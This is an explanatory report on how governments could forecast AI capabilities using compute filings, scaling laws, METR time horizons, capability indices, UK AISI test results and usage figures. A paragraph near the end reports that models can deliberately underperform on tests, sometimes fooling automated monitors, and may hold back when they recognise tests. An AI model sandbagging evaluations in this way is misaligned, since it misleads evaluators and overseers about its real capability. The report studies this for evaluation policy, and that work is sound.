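A scaling law is an equation, fitted to models of different sizes, that relates the resources used in training to the model's loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In its simplest form the law is:

L = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that the loss stays above however much compute is used, and a and b are fitted to data. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute lowers the part of the loss above L₀ by about 11 per cent. A developer can fit the curve to cheap training runs and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

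Scaling curves for loss work well enough for companies to rely on them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text. But a government wants to know when a model will be able to break into a network, and no scaling law for loss predicts that directly. A model's score on such a task may stay near zero while loss falls a long way, then rise quickly.

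Compute also buys more each year as developers find better training methods. Effective compute accounts for this. If developers can now reach the 2024 level of performance with a ninth of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ operations today counts as 9 × 10²⁶ in 2024 terms. The wait until some capability arrives is then:

years = ln(effective compute required ÷ effective compute now) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

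If, for example, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A capability that requires 1,000 times today's effective compute would then be about 2.8 years away.

The efficiency gain depends on the size of the run, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the invented example that "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, might save a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and three quarters at 10²⁵. A company that measured its progress on small runs would then understate it, and a smaller rival that copied the method would gain less. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months at close to current scale, which would keep the distortion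 small, and asks them to publish the data. A government could ask for the same data in a filing, as long as the form specified the run size for the measurement.

### Which errors matter

An error in any quantity inside the formula moves the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the error. With twelvefold annual growth, if efficiency today is half what the forecaster assumed, the forecast date should be ln 2 ÷ ln 12 of a year later, or about 3 months. If the capability requires a hundred times more compute than assumed, the date should be ln 100 ÷ ln 12 years later, or about 1.9 years.

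The illustrative growth rates are not far from current estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. Its 2025 study of model counts cites estimates of efficiency growth from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The table shows how the forecast changes with these rates, and includes a slow case in which training compute grows only as fast as chip sales.

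| Yearly growth in compute × efficiency | Twofold error in efficiency | Hundredfold error in the compute required | Wait for 1,000 times today's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 (illustration) | 3.3 months | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 × 3 (central) | 3.1 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 6 × 5.3 (fast) | 2.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 × 1.8 (slow) | 4.2 months | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
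| 2.5 × 1.8 (growth of chip sales) | 5.5 months | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

The faster effective compute grows, the less a mistake about its present level matters. As with time horizons, a mistake about the growth rate affects the forecast more. If a capability requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute, the range of growth rates alone gives forecasts from 2.0 to 4.6 years away.

Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total installed has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips for ever, but they have a lot of room to grow. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. About 150,000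 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak could do that in 100 days. That is less than 1 per cent of the world's supply, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and the supply 3.3-fold, the share would take about six years to reach 10 per cent. For the next few years, the size of the largest run therefore depends more on how companies choose to use their chips than on the total supply, and filings could cover those choices.

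Forecasters can't tell from filings how much compute a capability requires if nobody has yet built a model that has it. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that compute trends and scaling laws have real predictive value. But they note that nobody has independently validated the influential forecasting models built on compute, and that too few forecasts have come due to check how accurate forecasters are. Forecasters can do better by predicting a modest step beyond what models can already do. For example, if models have completed the easier half of a set of network intrusions, the compute those models used gives some idea of how much the harder half will take. To make that estimate, officials need the compute figure and the test results for the same model.

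### Why one run is a weaker guide than it was

Most of the evidence for predicting capability from compute comes from a period when pretraining used nearly all the compute and customers got roughly the model it produced. Developers can now raise capability in several ways with little or no change to the size of the main pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning has probably done the most to weaken the link. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists pretraining losses next to scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1, which had far more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127.

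GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. Its release in February 2025 disappointed many people, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how it seemed to confirm earlier headlines that scaling was dead. A forecaster who followed only pretraining would have expected GPT-4.5 to lead and could have concluded from its reception that progress was slowing, while o1 and o3 were pulling ahead.

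Officials could ask companies to report compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. They should also be careful about treating only new pretraining runs as new models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, even though only R1 could reason at length. That rule makes sense for counting large runs, but it would mislead someone trying to date the arrival of reasoning models.

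Synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models, has a more uncertain effect. According to Stanford HAI, mixing it with real data can sometimes speed up training by a factor of five to ten without improving the final model. A company that achieved a fivefold speedup could match last year's leading model with a fifth of the compute. There is still no firm evidence that synthetic data can replace real text in pretraining, and Epoch AI has projected that the supply of human text could run out between 2026 and 2032. If it did, extra compute would probably improve models less than past scaling curves imply. Careful data selection can also improve models substantially. With it, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

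Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering (inference), which lets it work through a problem at length or try many solutions. The same trained model can therefore do more next year if its owner can afford to run it longer. A report on the original training run would not show this improvement. A count of raw operations can also understate how fast inference capacity is growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

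Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, mostly affects forecasts of how a capability will spread. Somebody has to build the large model first, so its training run should still appear in the filings. The small model may then gain much of the same ability from a run too small to report. To interpret a small run, officials would need to know whether the company used a larger model as a teacher. Companies sometimes disclose this, as when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

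The LessWrong post raises a similar worry about spread. It argues that the low figures for Claude are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. However, a developer with less compute can't use an efficient method until it leaks or somebody else discovers it.

A government that collects reports only on data centres can miss a large training run spread over several sites. Suppose a company links three data centres, each with a peak of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. None of them would have reached the BIS threshold for a cluster. Together, at 35 per cent of peak to allow for slower connections, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. BIS also wanted companies to report training runs, which would have covered this case.

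### What filings add to public estimates

Outsiders can learn a lot about compute without filings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip information. The analysts judged whether each building was running from signs such as the blur of moving fans on the cooling towers and the cars parked outside.

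Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, somewhat more than the cluster in the worked example. If Huawei devoted the whole campus to one training run at 40 per cent of peak, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days and reach 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of Grok 4's run, in 90 days. With 16-bit numbers, it would perform roughly half as many operations in the same time. They put Horinger's capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

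Satellites can also give more notice than the BIS rule would have, because BIS would have asked companies for plans covering only the next six months. Horinger's Building 5 was a shell in February 2025 and was running by August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that buildings there take about two years on average from the start of the shell to near full operation, and it expects Building 6 to open in February 2028.

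The estimates are less certain where analysts have to guess what is inside a building. For Building 6, Epoch AI assumes 100,000 of a particular Huawei chip and multiplies by 76 per cent, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. National totals for China are even less certain, and much of the data centre capacity they count isn't for AI. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) write in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of that capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own estimates, so it has a reason to stress how bad the others are.

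A satellite image doesn't show who is using the chips or for what. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely through cloud services, so their location doesn't show who uses them. Horinger probably serves many customers, and a single 90-day run may never use the whole site. Filings would help most here, because a developer knows how it divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how it allocates compute.

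Public figures for training compute are also often unreliable. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't rule out. Where developers gave too little information, it often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about six months of progress if compute grows fivefold a year. The method is also circular for forecasting, because it uses test scores to estimate the compute that forecasters would then use to predict test scores. Filings with measured totals would fix both problems and let governments check projections like Epoch AI's.

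Measured compute totals would not have been enough to anticipate the Claude models of 2026, because the improvement came from Anthropic getting more out of each operation. Officials would have needed efficiency or loss figures over time. However, according to oaoage's summary, each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. A company can also shift its loss figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test.

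Even so, a company's own curve can give early notice. The curve Kaplan published in December 2026 includes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic chose to publish those data points and could leave out later ones, but under a reporting rule, a government would receive them every quarter.

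Governments would get these figures from only some of the world's developers. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. American filings could therefore cover most of the compute that matters for the largest training runs. For Chinese sites like Horinger, forecasters will have to keep relying on satellite images and guesses about the chips.

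## Forecasting from evaluation results

Officials can't forecast when a particular capability will arrive using compute reports alone. They also need to know what recent models could do in tests and how fast the results have improved.

Forecasters need a long record of scores, which a single benchmark seldom provides. Early models score close to zero, models a few generations later score close to 100 per cent, and the test can distinguish between models only in the range between. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high to be told apart. Forecasters therefore have to combine many short records into a long one. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, does this by measuring every task by how long it takes a human. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern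 of scores.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

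P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 0.7 (both invented). It will complete about 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. For a user who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the model's horizon is therefore only about two hours.

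Officials have to decide which success rate matters for the danger they are considering. A hospital that wants an AI agent to repair its software needs high reliability, whereas a criminal can try again after a failure. But retrying has limited benefit. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

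A 20-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take 20 hours for a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A regular employee would often need less time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to get a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

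### METR's November 2026 results

By the spring of 2026, the best models were almost too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of them.

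On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

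The new set also includes tasks that require judgement and that a computer can't mark. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, and every model a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR has too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will keep improving. The 27-hour figure also relies heavily on people's guesses, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates of how long the work would take.

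### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times today's estimated horizon of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach that horizon in about nine months, around September 2027. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028. The table also includes two rates that METR calculated in January 2026. The last column shows how much the wait would change if the true horizon today is 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours.

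| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Wait until 167 hours | Effect of a 2.3-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 9.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 4.3 months | METR, models since 2023, revised tasks | 11.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 5.4 months | METR, models since 2023, original tasks | 14.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 7 months | METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 18.4 months | 8.4 months |

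The two middle rates describe mostly the same models. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, making the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forecaster who compared January's figures with the previous year's could have mistaken the effect of the revision for faster progress.

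*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, is the source of the 2.3-fold error. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is consistent with METR's experience in January, because ErnestScribbler varied the human times but kept the same tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating growth.

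The extrapolation also assumes that going from 27 hours to 167 is about as hard as earlier sixfold increases were. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models crossed that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support for extrapolating. But nobody knows whether difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly somewhere between 27 hours and 167.

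*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, argued that horizons were growing about tenfold a year because companies were rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of total compute. METR's November figure is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not come by then. The reasoning still seems sound, since a company can't keep increasing one part of its compute faster than the total. If developers reported pretraining and reinforcement learning compute separately, officials could see when that source of growth was running out.

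Changing the tasks also makes it harder to check old forecasts. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March that looked much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, but Cotra was predicting results on the old tasks, which can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

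### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike most jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that top its capability index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that models have an 80 per cent success rate on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. The comparison requires converting index scores into time horizons, which adds error, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, OpenAI reported that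 its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, and a forecaster could allow for that. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. September 2027 may therefore be a reasonable forecast for a model that can complete half of METR's month-long tasks, but too early for one that can do a month of an engineer's ordinary work. Hacking probably falls between benchmark tasks and ordinary work, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, but a real network has defenders and much more clutter than a test.

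### How a capability index joins different tests

A time horizon requires human times for every task, which most benchmarks don't have. A capability index works from scores alone. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces it to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The equation is:

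expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose models A and B score 50 and 88 per cent on an old test, and models B and C score 12 and 50 per cent on a new one. Assume that a equals 1 for both tests, and set the old test's difficulty at 0. Model A's capability is then 0 and B's is 2, because 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is 0.88. Since B scores only 12 per cent on the new test, that test's difficulty must be 4, and so C's capability is 4. C is therefore four units above A, although they never took the same test. The equation predicts that C would score 98 per cent on the old test and A 2 per cent on the new one, so neither test could have measured the distance between them well.

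The estimates in this example all depend on model B. If B's training data had included some of the new test's questions and B had scored 50 per cent on it, the new test's estimated difficulty would be 2 instead of 4. C would then appear no better than B, and the index would show only half the progress. With hundreds of scores, one contaminated result matters much less, but contamination that affects a whole generation of models would distort the trend.

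The index's units are arbitrary. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that extends the method, follows Epoch AI in setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI converts index values into the scores that a model at that level should get on each benchmark. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the index by a year and find the expected score on, for example, a test of finding software flaws.

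This works badly for a capability that improves faster or slower than the rest. The four-axis post points out that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent, and it estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. An official worried about hacking could also fit the equation to cybersecurity tests alone. The result would be more relevant but noisier, since it would use far fewer scores.

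Forecasters can also use the index to express one country's or company's lead in months. If the best Chinese model scores 150 today and the first American model to score 150 came out eight months ago, the American lead is eight months. CAISI, which already evaluates models for the Commerce Department, is well placed to estimate this lead because it can use private tests. Public benchmarks will understate the lead if the trailing developer has tuned its model to them.

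### The UK government's own measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, comes closest to doing this analysis with privileged access. It has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

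The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level. Two years later, the best models completed half. In 2025, a model completed a cybersecurity task that typically requires ten years of experience for the first time. The success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent in mid-2025. The success rate on 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent.

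The institute also used METR's method to calculate a time horizon for cybersecurity, with experts estimating how long each task would take. The horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months or so. If it doubled exactly every eight months, it would grow from one hour to 167 hours in about five years, by mid-2030. METR's latest rate for software gives 2027. The two estimates cover different tasks and periods. A planner shouldn't treat 2030 as the institute's forecast, because the institute describes eight months as an upper bound and says that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

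The institute's tests on a "cyber range", a network of computers that imitates a real target, may be more useful for warning. A full attack has nine stages. The institute published results for the first three, testing each separately. Models increasingly managed the easiest of these, but seldom the other two. Results for each stage are useful because the success rate for a long attack can rise suddenly. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of nine stages, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack 13 per cent of the time. If the chance per stage rises to 95 per cent, it completes the attack 63 per cent of the time. Officials who saw only the result for the whole attack would notice little progress until late, even though the results by stage had been improving for some time.

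The institute found that its scores were probably too low. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and the same model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The better scaffold could also match an earlier level of performance while processing about 13 per cent as much text. A model can therefore become more dangerous after release without further training, and a trend in first test results would not show this.

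### Detecting a change of pace

The growth rate matters so much to a forecast that officials would want to know quickly if it changed. A leading company releases only a few frontier models a year, and each one scores somewhat above or below the trend. As an invented example, suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its models normally gain 15 points a year on some index, with a typical scatter of 2 points around the trend line. The pace then rises to 20 points a year. The standard error of the new slope is the scatter divided by the square root of the sum of the release dates' squared distances from their average.

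| Time since the change | Models | Standard error of the new slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 5.7 points a year |
| 1 year | 5 | 2.5 points a year |
| 2 years | 9 | 1.0 point a year |

After six months, the 5-point increase is smaller than the error. After a year, the increase is about twice the error, which would convince only some analysts. The evidence is strong after two years, but if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow a hundredfold in those two years.

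Analysts have had this argument about Anthropic. The company adapted Epoch AI's index to cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the company's scores aren't comparable with the public ones. METR examined Anthropic's data in autumn 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the company's models on a higher trend from the first Mythos model onwards.

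dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart on LessWrong with different selections of models. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so a line that runs from Opus models to Mythos models partly measures the change in size. dprkay thinks the likeliest explanation is a one-time jump when Mythos arrived plus a moderate acceleration afterwards, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well. According to dprkay, METR's evidence counts against a jump alone.

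The forecast depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. Suppose a capability is 40 index points away. At the old pace of 16 points a year, it would arrive in 30 months. A single jump of 8 points would shorten the wait to 24 months. If growth after that jump also continued at 1.63 times the old pace, the wait would be about 15 months.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain. A government with access to the internal scores would have more data points, but two of the unreleased models on the chart share dates with public ones. dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying model, and if so, they would add little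 independent information about the trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked across the industry and found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark on which models can't use external tools, but it might have missed a speed-up there because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. An average across benchmarks could hide or exaggerate the speed-up, depending on how many programming tests it includes.

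The statistical test can also affect the answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues, notes that the paper's method for detecting acceleration looks for a single date on which the pace changed. If AI gradually took over more research, the pace would rise a little every month, and this method might detect the acceleration late.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that benchmarks may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Suppose three successive models score 100, 110 and 120. Another scale could keep the same order but give them 100, 105 and 120, and steady progress would then look like acceleration. If scores only rank models, there is no answer to whether progress has sped up.

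The objection applies less to time horizons, because an hour is a real unit, though Fithian's results show that equal ratios of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. It also matters less for dating a specific event, because whether a model passes a given hacking test by June doesn't depend on the scale. A forecaster can choose any scale on which past progress was roughly a straight line, extend the line to the point where a model should pass the test, and later check whether the predicted date was right.

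### What standard reporting would fix

Two laboratories can test the same model and get very different results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up, so which model ranks higher depends on which of Astra's scores an analyst uses. METR saw smaller differences when it moved to new testing software. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes while o3's fell from 94 to 78, though the error ranges overlapped widely.

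A reporting rule could remove much of this variation by requiring two scores for each model, one from a standard set-up and one from the company's best set-up. The standard scores would give a consistent trend, and officials could use the difference between the two scores to estimate how much extra capability users might find later. The form should also record how many attempts and how much compute the model was allowed, and when it first achieved the result inside the company, since METR's trend uses release dates.

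Companies could also help connect old tests with new ones. METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A developer that has kept its old models can run them on new tasks, so that forecasters don't mistake the effect of changing the tasks for a change in the pace of progress. Filings would also fill gaps in METR's coverage. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test them all. Its public list of missing models has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

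Contamination is harder to address with a reporting form, because a company may not know which test questions are in its training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that evaluators keep private and refresh often. Officials could give companies a public set of tasks for their filings and run a secret set themselves. If a model did much better on the public set, officials would have reason to discount its filed scores.

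Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and standard forms would do little to address this. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By late 2025, researchers had not caught a model doing this during a test without being told to. If newer models became better at recognising tests and held back more, forecasters would see an apparent slowdown while progress continued.

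Better forms also wouldn't provide human times for very long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require more than 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. For 167-hour tasks, this would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A government could afford to hire enough people to finish in a few months, but it would have to start soon, because at the rate METR measured in November, models will complete half of 167-hour tasks by September 2027.

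## What usage, revenue and internal deployment figures add

Companies also know how much customers use their models and pay for them, and what employees do with models that aren't yet on sale. Sales and customer use mostly reflect existing capabilities and how widely they have spread. Internal use can give some notice of capabilities still to come.

### What customers' use can show

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that governments could collect after a model's release into three types. Integration data cover how models get into products and which industries adopt them. Usage data cover what people do with those products, and incident and impact data cover the consequences. The paper proposes collecting the data to manage risk, but some of it would also help forecasters.

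One usage figure is inference volume, the computing used to answer customers' requests. The cloud companies that host models could report it by industry and region. If hospitals' volume doubled every year, health officials could estimate when most hospitals would depend on AI, but not when a model could first break into a hospital's network.

Another item, how often applications give models tools such as a web browser, comes closer to measuring capability, and Stein and colleagues suggest using it to judge AI's potential to work autonomously. Customers seldom keep giving models long jobs that the models fail to finish, so a steady rise in unattended work would be some evidence that benchmark gains carry over to ordinary jobs. Forecasters have a reason to want that evidence in Naam's comparison of METR's tasks with real work.

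Incident counts are harder to interpret because they rise with use as well as with capability. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate per request has fallen by a third. The increase then reflects wider use and is no reason to think models have become more dangerous.

Surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses about their use of AI, can cover companies that run downloadable models on their own machines, where no hosting company can see the usage. But if the only question is whether a firm uses AI, a firm where one person drafts emails with it counts the same as a firm whose AI agents do the accounts. Adoption figures also differ in what they measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent of software developers used AI tools daily, and a statement by Alphabet that AI generates half of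 Google's new code. A forecaster can follow either figure over time but can't combine them, because the first is a share of developers and the second is a share of code.

With a consistent series, a forecaster can estimate when adoption will reach some level. The usual assumption is an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling:

ln(p / (K − p)) = c + r × t

Here p is the share of users at time t, K is the ceiling, and c and r are fitted to the data. Suppose the share of hospitals using some AI system rises from 10 to 20 per cent in a year (an invented example). If every hospital will eventually use one, half will do so about 1.7 years later. If the ceiling is 60 per cent, reaching half takes 2.5 years, and if it is 40 per cent, the share never reaches half. The early figures are consistent with all three ceilings, so the forecaster also needs evidence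 about hospitals to estimate the ceiling.

### Capability or diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the pace of adoption matters more than the pace of invention. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last tends to be slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals and banks have further reason to be cautious, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators watch them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecast that models will complete month-long tasks by September 2027 is of little use for predicting when the economy will change, and adoption data deserve more attention than test scores.

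There is some support for this even inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents, finds that agents still need a good deal of steering. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A hospital will probably find the agents harder to use than OpenAI's own researchers do.

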